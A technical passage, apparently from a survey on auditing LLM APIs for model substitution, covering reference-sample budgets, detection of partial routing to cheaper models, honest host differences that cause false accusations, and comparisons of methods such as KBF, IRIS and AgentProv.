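| Model Equality Testing | about 250 | about 250 | Local copy |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 10,000 | 100 | Local copy |

### The cheapest division of calls

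How large a reference should be depends on how many checks will use it. The calculation is simplest when the audit compares two averages. Suppose the auditor asks a model to pick 3 or 7 and scores each 7 as one and each 3 as zero. The auditor averages the score over N reference calls and over n verification calls and compares the two results. If σ² is the variance of a single score, and all calls are independent, the difference between the averages has variance

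σ² · (1/N + 1/n)

Only the sum 1/N + 1/n matters for precision, so the auditor can make up for a smaller n with a larger N. Suppose the audit needs a sum of 0.02, which a hundred calls in each phase would achieve. For a score that is 1 about half the time, this sum gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Now suppose the auditor plans K checks against the same reference, at the same price per call. The total number of calls is N + K·n. One more reference call lowers 1/N by about 1/N². Adding one call to every check lowers 1/n by about 1/n², but takes K calls, so the reduction per call is 1/(K·n²). If one of these reductions were larger than the other, the auditor could shift calls towards it and reach the same precision for less. At the cheapest division they are therefore equal:

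1/N² = 1/(K·n²), and so N = n√K

If v is the required value of 1/N + 1/n, this gives n = (1 + 1/√K)/v and N = (1 + √K)/v. The table shows rounded results for v = 0.02.

| Checks (K) | Reference calls (N) | Calls per check (n) | Total calls | Total with 100 per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 208 | 66 | 866 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 550 | 55 | 6,050 | 10,100 |
| 365 | 1,005 | 53 | 20,210 | 36,600 |

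With 100 checks, the auditor saves 40% of the calls. The saving is always less than half, because n must stay above 50. At 50 verification calls, 1/n is already 0.02, which leaves no room for error in the reference.

When verification and reference calls have different prices, the number of checks inside the square root is multiplied by the price of a verification call divided by the price of a reference call. If a relay charges a tenth of the official price, the best reference for 100 checks is about 3.2 times as large as one check, instead of ten times. For a model that runs on the auditor's own machines, reference calls may cost almost nothing, which favors a very large reference.

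The same rule applies approximately to the chi-squared test in Miao's relay audit, because the test's power against small differences also depends on 1/N + 1/n. That audit uses 1,000 reference replies and 50 verification replies per probe, a 20-to-1 ratio that is cheapest when K is 400. For the four models it prices, the reference costs between $0.06 and $0.96, about as much as 20 audits.

Someone who plans only ten audits could get the same precision with about 1,000 reference calls in all and 313 calls per audit. The total would fall from 7,500 calls to about 4,100, but each audit would send the relay 63 more calls. Enlarging the reference beyond 5,000 calls would save at most about 12 calls per audit, since even an unlimited reference would leave about 238.

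### When there are many possible replies

A comparison of averages reduces every reply to one number. An auditor who compares whole distributions of replies can gain more from a large reference. Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, worked out the exchange for two unknown distributions with at most s possible outcomes. Let ε be the smallest difference worth detecting, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. Given a reference sample of size N, the other sample must have a size of about

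n ≈ max( s/(√N · ε²), √s/ε² )

up to a constant factor. The formula holds once N is at least about s^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). Quadrupling the reference halves the verification sample until the second term takes over.

For a fixed ε and 1,000 possible replies, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000, reference and verification samples of equal size would each be proportional to 1,000^(2/3), which is 100. If the reference grows to a size proportional to 1,000, the verification sample can shrink to one proportional to √1,000, or about 32. These figures omit unknown constants, so they are not actual budgets, but the verification sample shrinks by a factor of about three, whereas in a comparison of averages it could at most halve. When there are many possible replies, a small sample contains most of them once or not at all, and a large reference helps by showing which replies are common.

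Past that point, further reference calls do not help. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability (2020)* treats an unlimited reference as equivalent to knowing the distribution exactly, and even then the auditor needs verification samples. Part of this requirement, proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε² for an error probability δ, does not depend on the size of the reference. These are worst-case results, and well-chosen probes can need far fewer calls because their ε is large.

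If an API returns log probabilities, a single reference query per prompt can replace a large sample. In *Ventor-QTest (2026)*, the auditor reads the probabilities of the possible answers from that query and groups the remaining probability as "other". The auditor then sends the same prompt to the suspect endpoint many times and counts the answers. This works only if the developer of the genuine model exposes the probabilities, which Anthropic did not do when Cai and colleagues surveyed the market.

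### Who sees the calls

A larger reference also reduces what the operator of a relay sees, because only the verification calls go through the relay. In the example with 100 checks, it cuts those calls from 10,000 to 5,500, which gives the operator fewer examples from which to learn what an audit looks like. An auditor worried about this may reasonably build a larger reference than the cheapest division requires.

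The pilot in IRIS also stays hidden from the operator, because Zhang and colleagues run it only on endpoints whose models they know. This requires a reference source that the auditor can trust. Fang and colleagues got their references through OpenRouter and fixed the host for each model. They used Google's servers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon Bedrock for Claude Opus 4.6. Miao used official APIs for most models but ran GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Ultra on his team's own machines. If the reference host had served an altered model, the auditor would have flagged the honest relays and passed any that had made the same alteration.

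### One unlucky reference affects every check

An error in the reference affects every check that uses it. Suppose the auditor uses 100 calls in each phase and flags an endpoint when the averages differ by more than 14 percentage points, which should happen to an honest endpoint in 5% of checks. About one reference in twenty will be off by 10 points or more by chance. If the error is exactly 10 points, the auditor would flag an honest endpoint in about 22% of checks. Repeating the check with the same reference would not correct this. Several honest relays compared with that reference could also fail together, and their results would seem to confirm one another.

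A larger reference reduces this problem. With 550 reference calls and 55 verification calls, an equally unlucky reference would be off by about 4 points, and the auditor would flag an honest endpoint in about 8% of checks. The larger reference helps even more when an auditor averages the results of 100 checks. In that case, 1/N + 1/(K·n) falls from 0.0101 with 100 calls per phase, where nearly all of it comes from the reference, to 0.0020 with 550 reference calls and 55 verification calls.

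Published error rates may not show this risk. Miao ran 1,000 audits for each pair of models but compared them with one stored reference per claimed model, so the results depend on chance variation in only 16 references. With 1,000 replies per probe, the effect is probably small. Before making an accusation, an auditor can collect a fresh reference and check whether the mismatch remains.

### How long a reference lasts

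Fang and colleagues tested 16 models repeatedly against their March 2026 references. All 16 still matched after seven weeks. The change in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B appeared in the ninth week, along with a borderline result for Llama 4 Scout. In September, 179 days after the start, they tested 11 of the endpoints again, and all but GLM-5 still matched. Its mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor who still relied on the March reference would have flagged a relay that honestly passed requests to that endpoint.

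When a suspect fails, the auditor can test whether the reference is out of date by sending the same probes to the reference endpoint. If both fail, the reference is out of date. This test takes about as many queries as one check and is needed only after a failure, though an auditor who wants to notice changes early can run it on a schedule.

Ageing also limits how large a reference is worth building, because K includes only the checks made before the next enrollment. If an auditor checks daily and replaces the reference every seven weeks, K is 49, and the best split in the earlier example is 400 reference calls and about 57 calls per check. A year of auditing then takes about 23,800 calls, 18% more than if one reference lasted all year. An audit service that shares a reference among many customers has a much higher K in the same seven weeks, so a larger reference is worth building.

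### When the only reference is the endpoint's own past

An auditor may want to know whether a developer has quietly changed a closed model on its own API. Without an outside copy of the weights or an independent host, the auditor can only compare the endpoint with records of its earlier behavior. Fang and colleagues list several methods for doing this. One uses border inputs, which are prompts to which the model can give different answers even at temperature zero.

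A reference of this kind can reveal a change but cannot show that the endpoint was genuine when the record began. If the provider had already substituted a cheaper model by then, the substitute would pass every later check. A legitimate update would look the same as a substitution unless the developer announced it. The auditor also sends the reference calls to the party under audit, so a larger reference no longer reduces what that party sees. Fang and colleagues consider these methods poorly suited to relays, which change their hosts and settings too often for an auditor to collect a stable history.

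## How the cost rises when only some requests are diverted

The budgets so far assume that a single model answers every request. A provider can instead divert only some requests to a cheaper model, which saves less money but is harder to detect. If the substitute costs a tenth as much to run, diverting 10% of requests saves 9% of running costs. The share of requests that the provider diverts is the routing fraction, ε. An auditor must choose the smallest ε worth detecting before setting a budget, because the number of calls needed rises steeply as ε falls.

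### Why an average hides a small fraction

If the genuine model's replies to a prompt follow the distribution P and the substitute's follow R, the endpoint's replies follow the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

ε is 0 for an honest endpoint and 1 for full substitution. The formula assumes that the provider chooses a model for each request at random, regardless of what the request contains or where earlier requests went.

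In the earlier example, the genuine model picks 3 in 20% of calls and the cheaper model picks it in 80%. Diverting a tenth of requests to the cheaper model (ε = 0.1) raises the share of 3s only to 26%, a tenth of the increase from full substitution. The chance error in a share falls with the square root of the number of calls, so detecting a gap one tenth the size takes roughly 100 times as many calls. For a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 95%, seven calls are enough to detect full substitution, but the auditor needs about 530 at ε = 0.1, even with a perfect reference.

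Each diverted reply is as distinctive as before, but averaging it with nine genuine replies makes it harder to detect. An auditor may therefore do better by looking for individual replies that the genuine model would hardly ever give.

### Counting tells

In Bruckner's test with numbers from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always chose 42. A single 47 from an endpoint sold as Qwen3-Max is therefore strong evidence of another model, even if every other reply is 42. A reply that is rare for the genuine model and common for the substitute is called a tell.

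In IRIS, Zhang and colleagues find tells with the same score that they use for full substitution, which is high when a reply looks unlike the genuine model's. Any reply that scores above a threshold counts as a tell. Let q be the share of the substitute's replies that are tells, and suppose for now that the genuine model almost never produces one. Each call then has a probability of εq of returning a tell, and the probability that m calls return none is

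(1 − εq)^m ≤ e^(−εqm)

If the auditor flags the endpoint as soon as one tell appears, this is the probability of missing the substitution. Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable miss probability δ gives

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq), rounded up

With ε = 0.1, q = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 3.00 and the denominator is 0.08, so 38 calls are enough. Halving ε raises the budget to 75 calls. The budget grows as 1/ε because the auditor only has to see one tell, rather than measure a small shift in an average.

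The formula also applies when a provider uses several substitutes, with ε as the total share of requests diverted to them and q as the tell rate of the substitute that is hardest to detect.

### The reference calls behind the 38

If a rule flags an endpoint at the first tell, a single tell from the genuine model causes a false alarm. Let α₁ be the honest tell rate, the share of the genuine model's replies that count as tells. Over 38 calls, the chance of a false alarm is at most 38 × α₁. To keep it below 5%, α₁ must be below 0.05/38, or about 0.0013.

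The auditor has to confirm this with reference replies. If N replies from the genuine model contain no tells, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0013 once

(1 − 0.05/38)^N ≤ 0.05

which takes about 2,280 replies. A single tell among them raises the requirement to about 3,600. These replies must also be separate from those the auditor used to choose the threshold, since a threshold set just above the highest score in a sample will always seem free of tells in that sample.

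The audit therefore needs about 60 reference replies for every verification call, even if the auditor runs it only once. When the auditor compared two averages, a single check needed only as many reference replies as verification calls. The table shows how the size of the reference limits what an audit can detect. The call limits come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column applies the formula above with q = 0.8 and 95% power.

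| Reference replies, none of them a tell | Most verification calls at 5% false alarms | Smallest detectable ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 23% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 166 | 2.3% |

A reference that is too small produces false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues set thresholds using 1,000 replies, the false-positive rate was 9% to 14% on random 16-bit strings, well above the target, and at most 4% on eight-digit strings. A larger reference of several thousand one-line replies is still cheap to collect.

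### When the genuine model also produces tells

For some pairs of models, no threshold makes tells rare enough. The auditor then has to count the tells and test whether there are more than the genuine model would produce. For a small ε, this takes about

m ≈ (z_α + z_δ)² · α₁(1 − α₁) / (ε²(q − α₁)²)

calls, where z_α and z_δ depend on the two error rates and both equal 1.64 when those rates are 5%. The square of ε appears because the auditor is again measuring a small shift in a share. In the example with 3 and 7, a 3 is simply a poor tell, with an honest rate of 20%.

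The next table gives approximate budgets for q = 0.8, a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 95%. The budgets in the last two columns are somewhat higher than the formula gives because they also include the variation that diverted replies add.

| Routing fraction | Genuine model almost never gives a tell | Tells in 5% of genuine replies | Tells in 20% of genuine replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 15 | 38 |
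| 20% | 19 | 46 | 140 |
| 10% | 38 | 145 | 530 |
| 5% | 75 | 480 | 2,030 |
| 1% | 375 | 9,800 | 48,600 |

The quality of the tells hardly matters when the provider diverts 40% of requests, but at 1% it determines whether an audit is feasible.

For some pairs, the budget grows faster than 1/ε but more slowly than 1/ε². A stricter threshold lowers both tell rates, and the budget depends on how quickly q falls as α₁ approaches zero. If q falls in proportion to α₁^κ, the budget grows as ε^(−1/(1−κ)), which is 1/ε for κ = 0 and 1/ε² for κ = ½. In pools of 17 and 45 models, Zhang and colleagues found that 62% to 85% of the pairs with a wide enough gap between the two tell rates were consistent with the 1/ε law. They also tested closer relatives, with Qwen3-8B as the genuine model and three other sizes of Qwen3 as substitutes, and measured κ between 0.18 and 0.31 when they ignored the length and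 format of the replies. At those values, halving ε multiplies the number of calls by about 2.3 to 2.7.

An exact 1/ε law would hold only if the substitute gave some replies that the genuine model never gives. Models that share a vocabulary and sample at random give every string some probability, so Zhang and colleagues treat the law as a description of the range they tested. It may not hold for much smaller fractions.

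### What IRIS detected

To test these predictions, Zhang and colleagues collected real replies from 17 models through OpenRouter and mixed them to imitate a provider that diverts requests. With eight random digits per reply, the median pair needed roughly 64 calls at ε = 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, in line with the 1/ε law. At these batch sizes, a mixed batch scores higher than an honest one 95% of the time. This comparison does not fix a false-positive rate, so the figures show how hard detection is but are not audit budgets. In another trial, with six frontier models, the median pair needed about 64 calls at 10%, and for several pairs the auditor could not detect diversion of 5% to 10% even with 256 calls.

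The audit that Zhang and colleagues propose for actual use makes 80 calls. It sets the threshold so that about 5% of genuine replies are tells, measures that rate again on a fresh sample of genuine replies, and flags the endpoint if its tell rate is significantly higher. This design needs fewer reference replies than waiting for a single tell, but the number of calls it needs grows as 1/ε². Its mean power was 0.85 at ε = 30%, 0.67 at 20%, 0.30 at 10% and 0.11 at 5%.

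Those means cover 218 of the 272 ordered pairs. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other 54 because the substitute's tell rate was less than 15 percentage points above the genuine model's. Most of the excluded pairs involved a few advertised models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The audit reached 95% power at ε = 30% on only about half of all 272 pairs.

The mean false-positive rate was 0.017, but for one pair it was 0.56. The high rates came from 22 pairs whose fresh sample of genuine replies happened to contain no tells, so the test assumed an honest tell rate of zero. Replacing the zero with an upper confidence bound, as KBF does for its mismatch rate, reduced the mean to 0.0065 and the power at 30% to 0.78. One pair still had a false-positive rate of 0.39.

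Small samples also make planned budgets too low. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used about 33 calibration replies per calculation to estimate how many calls each pair would need for 90% power at ε = 30%. The estimates averaged 112 calls, but the audits reached a mean power of only 73%, and fewer than one pair in five met the target. An auditor who has only a few dozen replies from each model should probably treat the calculated budget as a minimum.

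Zhang and colleagues also ran five live audits through OpenRouter, but they diverted the requests themselves. The audit passed the one honest stream and flagged the four mixed ones, one of which contained a substitute, Qwen-2.5-72B, that was missing from the library. The result was borderline with 80 calls, and a reliable verdict took at least 160.

### Estimating the fraction

A customer who wants a refund needs to know how many requests the provider diverted. If f is the share of replies that are tells, the estimate is

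ε ≈ (f − α₁) / (q − α₁)

Suppose 20 of 80 replies are tells (f = 0.25), with α₁ = 0.05 and q = 0.8. The estimate is 0.20/0.75, or 27%. If the auditor does not know the substitute, q is also unknown, but it cannot exceed 1. Setting q = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.20/0.95, or 21%.

On the simulated streams, the estimates for known substitutes were typically within about 4 percentage points of the truth. A single audit can be further off. In one live audit, the estimate was 43% when Zhang and colleagues had diverted only about 30% of the requests.

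### Obscure facts, ten to a request

Partial substitution is harder to detect with KBF because it puts up to ten questions in one request, and the provider routes the whole request to one model. Suppose an auditor packs 200 questions into 20 requests and the provider diverts 10% of requests. There is a 12% chance that every request reaches the genuine model, so no test could have power much above 88%. If the auditor sent the questions one at a time, some of them would almost certainly reach the substitute.

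Fang and colleagues therefore count each request as one observation. They send every batch of questions to the suspect twice and also have a stored run of the genuine model for each batch. Each suspect run scores +1 if its share of mismatched answers is higher than the stored run's, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if they are equal. To see how high the total score could be by chance, they repeatedly pick one of the three runs in each batch at random, treat it as the genuine model's, and recalculate the total.

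With two runs, the test reached 95% power when 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget substitute, or 22% to 55% when the substitute was in the same class as the advertised model. With one run, the ranges were 22% to 50% and 34% to 75%, respectively. GLM-5 answering in place of Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest of the eight pairs to detect, at 55% with two runs. All these results come from simulations in which Fang and colleagues replayed archived answers 10,000 times for each pair, without making new API calls.

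KBF is thus much weaker against partial substitution than against full substitution, where it caught every switch to a model in the same or a lower price class. Sending fewer questions per request would probably help but require more calls.

### Unusual replies to ordinary prompts

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts tells in replies to ordinary conversations, coding requests and mathematics questions. The method requires the genuine model's weights, and the auditor sends each prompt to the suspect endpoint once.

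The auditor runs every reply through a local copy of the advertised model and records how surprising each token is, as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The score of a reply is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

where the last two quantities describe text sampled from the advertised model itself. A provider that runs the model at a higher temperature makes all replies more surprising, which could look like substitution. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero, and only then counts the replies with z above 3.

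If the scores followed a normal curve, 200 genuine replies would include fewer than one such reply on average. Honest providers also use settings that changing the temperature does not fully reproduce, so Mei and colleagues generate replies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the threshold for the worst of them. Across their four test conditions, the threshold ranged from five to eight unusual replies out of 200, and an endpoint had to exceed it to be flagged. When a provider diverts 10% of requests, only about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, so a large share of those must be unusual for the endpoint to be flagged.

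The table shows the power at 200 calls for some of the substitutes. Short replies have at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Replies | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | Short | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | Short | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
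| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | Long | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Long | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At ε = 10%, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and test condition. In the other three, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. Doubling the calls to 400 raised the power from 0.33 to 0.62 for short replies from the outside host, but the power stayed at zero for long replies from the developer's own platform. The same release was detectable when an outside host served it, which suggests that the test partly detects how a host runs a model.

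Mei and colleagues also adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test to their calibration. Both had zero power on short replies at ε = 10% with 200 calls. This fits the argument that comparing whole samples hides a small fraction of diverted requests, though much of the loss may come from requiring both tests to accept so many legitimate configurations.

The study measured false-positive rates on real replies from 26 honest endpoints, and the highest was 6.9%. The power figures come from simulated mixtures of the substitute's real API replies and genuine replies that Mei and colleagues generated on their own machines. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time.

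These three studies show that auditors can detect mixtures that researchers created. None establishes that a commercial provider was diverting part of its traffic, or how large a fraction such a provider would divert.

### When routing is not random

The calculation behind the 38 calls treats each call as an independent draw. Calls within a session are not independent if the provider keeps each session on one model. If the provider diverts 10% of sessions and the auditor makes all 38 calls in one session, the audit has a 90% chance of never reaching the substitute model.

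Zhang and colleagues simulated an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini that diverted 30% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With 80 calls, the test's power was 1.00 when each call was routed independently, 0.97 when routing stayed the same for about four calls at a time, and 0.77 when it stayed the same for about 16. In the last case, the 80 calls amount to about five independent draws. The estimate of ε, the diverted fraction, was still right on average, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 35% of the time. The false-positive rate does not rise, because an honest endpoint has no diverted blocks.

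A provider can also divert requests only at certain times. If it substitutes a cheaper model only at peak hours, calls made at night will not detect the substitution, however many there are. If it instead diverts all requests during a random 10% of hours, the auditor needs calls in 29 different hours to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the diverted hours. The auditor can spread the same number of calls over different days and times, but the verdict then takes longer.

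The same arithmetic applies to accounts. If a provider diverts every request from 10% of its customers, an auditor with one account sees either full substitution or none, and an auditor with ten accounts has only a 65% chance of having an affected one. Customers who want to know what they receive can avoid this problem by auditing from their own accounts.

The price a customer pays may matter too. Fang and colleagues audited seven relay platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two price tiers, low and upgraded. They flagged the low tier on five platforms and the upgraded tier on one. An auditor who had bought only the upgraded tier would have missed most of these failures.

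Routing by content is harder to audit because ε then differs between kinds of request. A provider might send short, easy questions to a small model and long coding tasks to the genuine one. An audit that asks for random digits would then overstate the fraction of programmers' requests that are diverted, and if the provider did the reverse, the audit might find nothing. Fang and colleagues warn that their estimate may not represent the provider's traffic as a whole if routing depends on content. An auditor can draw prompts from the kind of work the customer does, but a separate verdict on each kind of work needs its own set of calls. At ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, five kinds of request would take 190 calls instead of 38. A provider could also route by whether a request looks like part of an audit, and extra calls of the same kind would not reveal that.

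## Honest differences between endpoints and the risk of false accusation

Two endpoints can serve the same model and still answer differently, because each host chooses its own settings, software and hardware. If auditors ignore these differences, they will accuse providers who have not substituted another model, and a larger query budget makes such false accusations more likely.

### How two honest endpoints come to differ

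A host can add a system prompt before the customer's message. The customer does not see this text but usually pays for it, so the bill can reveal it. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the input tokens billed at 75 endpoints on OpenRouter with the number that each model's official template should produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints. Some of these hosts used a shorter template or billed inconsistent amounts, but nine consistently billed for extra tokens, up to 25 per message.

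Parikh found much larger additions. A one-line question that was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o was billed as 1,247 on Grok 4.7. But a normal token count does not rule out hidden text. GPT-5.5 correctly gave the current date even though the question was billed as only 11 tokens, so the date must have reached the model outside the billed input. Even a short system prompt changes the answers. When Parikh gave 14 models the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the accuracy of his identification method fell from 98% to 89%.

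Hosts also differ in whether they let a model reason before it answers. Parikh tested 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 of them, on none at three, and on 38% at one.

Reduced numerical precision is harder to classify as an honest difference or a substitution. Zhu and colleagues treat a 4-bit version of a model as a substitution that an audit should catch. Fang and colleagues treat reduced precision as legitimate and count it in KBF's favor that the method flagged none of nine hosts that served GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2 at reduced precision. A more sensitive test, which compared the same answers question by question, distinguished four of the nine from the reference. Whether such a host is honest depends on what it promised its customers, which an auditor has to establish before choosing a test.

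Finally, the load on a server can change a reply. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the processor adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B produced 80 distinct completions in 1,000 calls at temperature zero.

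### Identical requests to the same endpoint

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured how often an endpoint gives conflicting answers to the same query. They had planned to use a language model to judge partly finished arithmetic solutions, and they preregistered the study, setting its pass marks before collecting the data. The study never got beyond checking whether the judge was consistent.

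In the main check, the judge ranked ten candidate solutions in each of 100 requests. A day later, Zhu and Zhang sent exactly the same requests to the same model name. Their plan required at least 99 identical rankings, but they got 78. The model name and every other recorded detail of the responses did not change.

In a follow-up with 1,000 calls over two days, the median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so the delay did not explain the disagreement. Across four providers, the same-day figure ranged from 74% to 88%. Some APIs return a fingerprint, a code meant to identify the server's configuration, but it did not predict which replies would agree. OpenAI's code took 19 values in one day of testing, and replies with the same code agreed no more often than replies with different codes. About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though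 its code stayed the same.

Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server, with software designed to remove the effect of batch size. Repeated rankings differed in 1.3% of cases when the server was otherwise idle, and in 10.75% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Load can therefore cause instability of this size, but the experiment does not show that it does so at commercial hosts.

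The 78% figure probably overstates the problem for most audits, because a single swap anywhere in a list of ten counts as a failure. In the same 100 repeats, the judge's first choice matched 95 times, and the order of any two candidates matched 98.6% of the time. The study used only one kind of task, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their design made the candidates unusually hard to separate. They also disclose that they fixed part of the second campaign's calibration after seeing two early results, although they had set the 99% mark before the replay.

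An auditor can avoid the same problem by measuring how often the reference endpoint's answers contradict its earlier ones before choosing a threshold, as KBF does. When Fang and colleagues enrolled 28 endpoints in September 2026, the median endpoint gave new answers that contradicted 6.7% of its stored ones.

Repetition reduces random noise of this kind, but not a steady difference between two hosts, such as a hidden prompt. Zhu and Zhang estimate by simulation that combining five rankings into one would raise exact agreement from about 80% to 98%.

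### Why more queries make it worse

Suppose the genuine model picks 7 over 3 in 50% of calls, and an honest host's system prompt raises this to 53%. The auditor knows the 50% figure exactly and flags any endpoint whose share of 7s is significantly above it, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. With 100 calls per check, the auditor will flag the honest host in about 14% of checks. This rises to about 59% with 1,000 calls and over 99% with 5,000.

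The test is working correctly in each case, because it checks whether the two distributions are exactly equal and they differ. The 5% rate applies only to endpoints that match the reference exactly. More calls make a small mismatch easier to detect but no more important.

Parikh's audit of OpenRouter shows the effect on real services. In it, 92 of 96 endpoints matched the advertised model. Parikh also used about 384 answers from each endpoint to test whether it matched the other providers of the same model, and this test flagged 22 endpoints. These included the four he could not identify as the advertised model, but the other 18 appeared to serve the right model somewhat differently. A few of the 18 may have been flagged because Parikh pooled the other providers' answers without removing the four mismatches. For example, one of the three endpoints advertised as Llama 4 Maverick served Gemma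 4, and the two that did serve Maverick both failed the test.

Audits that rely on random choices are especially sensitive to the host. Fang and colleagues point out that IRIS can tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers that serve the same model. This is useful for studying hosts but a weakness in an audit meant to detect substitution.

### Five methods under six deployment settings

Fang and colleagues tested how well five methods work under settings that a legitimate service might use. They ran five models under six configurations each. One configuration had no added prompt, and the other five gave the model a role, such as customer support or medical triage. The temperature ranged from 0 to 0.7, and two configurations also inserted retrieved documents. They tested each method in 30 honest trials, in which the endpoint served the advertised model, and 60 trials in which it served a different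 one. One of the methods, ZeroPrint, measures how much the replies change when the auditor slightly alters the prompt.

The table also gives the false alarms from a separate test on 16 models without these added settings.

| Method | False alarms without added settings (16 trials) | False alarms under the six settings (30 trials) | Substitutions detected under the six settings (60 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
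| KBF | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 5 | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 1 | 23 | 45 |
| Model Equality Testing | 1 | 29 | 60 |

Model Equality Testing detected every substitution but also flagged almost every honest endpoint, so a flag from it is little evidence of substitution. IRIS did better, but in the earlier example of 900 honest and 100 dishonest endpoints, most of the endpoints it flagged would still be honest (180, compared with 80 dishonest ones).

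Fang and colleagues both developed KBF and ran the comparison. The conditions suited KBF, which uses questions selected for stable answers under varied settings. The researchers say IRIS and Model Equality Testing need a temperature above zero, but two of the six configurations used zero. For IRIS, they built the reference at temperature 1 and reused it for audits at lower temperatures. They added 16 models to LLMmap's existing library and replaced ZeroPrint's threshold because its developers had set it for a different task.

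The first column helps separate the effect of the settings from other problems. Model Equality Testing went from one false alarm in 16 trials to 29 in 30, so the settings very likely caused the increase. IRIS had about the same false-positive rate in both tests, 25% and 20%, which suggests a different cause. The reference may be the problem, since Fang and colleagues set the IRIS threshold with only 120 replies from each genuine model.

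KBF's perfect score should also be treated with some caution. It raised no false alarms in 30 honest trials, but these involved only five models, and even if the trials were independent, the result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. In a wider test with 16 models and five other configurations, KBF raised two false alarms in 80 trials, both for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose answers are unusually inconsistent. A prompt can also cause a false alarm by changing how a model answers KBF's factual questions. A system prompt requesting approximate answers raised the mismatch rate of Kimi-K2-0905 to 20%, and KBF flagged the endpoint although it served the right model.

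### Widening what counts as honest

An audit's null hypothesis is that the endpoint is honest, and the auditor rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor can widen this hypothesis to cover a range of legitimate settings, usually by choosing the threshold for the legitimate setting that produces the most false alarms.

Allowing for honest differences reduces a test's power. In the example with 3 and 7, suppose a cheaper model picks 7 in 60% of calls. An auditor who treats only 50% as honest needs about 270 calls to detect it with 95% power. An auditor who accepts anything up to 53% needs about 540, and cannot detect a substitute that stays within the accepted range with any number of calls. At realistic budgets, a test can lose all its power, as the two older tests in *API-TAIL* did.

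Fang and colleagues measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed substitutions for KBF by replacing its usual bound with a fixed margin above the genuine model's own mismatch rate. A margin of 1 percentage point produced two false alarms in 16 honest trials, and margins of 2 and 3 points each produced one. Between 4 and 6 points, there were no false alarms and the audit still caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price class. The first missed substitution appeared at 7 points, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and at 10 points the audit caught 93.5%. An auditor can therefore tolerate a fair amount of honest variation when the possible substitutes are very different from the genuine model, but much less when they are closely related to it.

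Widening also protects a host only if its settings are on the auditor's list. A host with an unusual prompt may still fail the audit, and a long list may allow changes that customers would object to, such as 4-bit weights.

### A signal that settings disturb less

Another remedy is to measure something that prompts and templates rarely change. AgentProv uses tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to a program to do something, such as add a calendar entry. For example, the auditor asks the model to schedule a meeting and offers four tools that do the same job under different names, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". Each model consistently favors some names over others. A hidden prompt may change the wording of a reply but is less likely to change which tool the model picks.

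The standard audit uses 20 tasks of this kind, with 50 calls for each. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools every time and records how often the model picks each one, calls no tool or makes a malformed call. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the reference's shares of these outcomes and the suspect's. As in Model Equality Testing, the auditor then shuffles the replies between the two samples to see how large this sum could be by chance.

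The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarm when Wang and colleagues compared each model with itself. They then gave five small models three different system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Since the weights never changed, every rejection was a false alarm. In 15 trials each, AgentProv raised one false alarm, Model Equality Testing raised 10, and the rank-based uniformity test raised 8. The single space alone made Model Equality Testing reject three of the five models.

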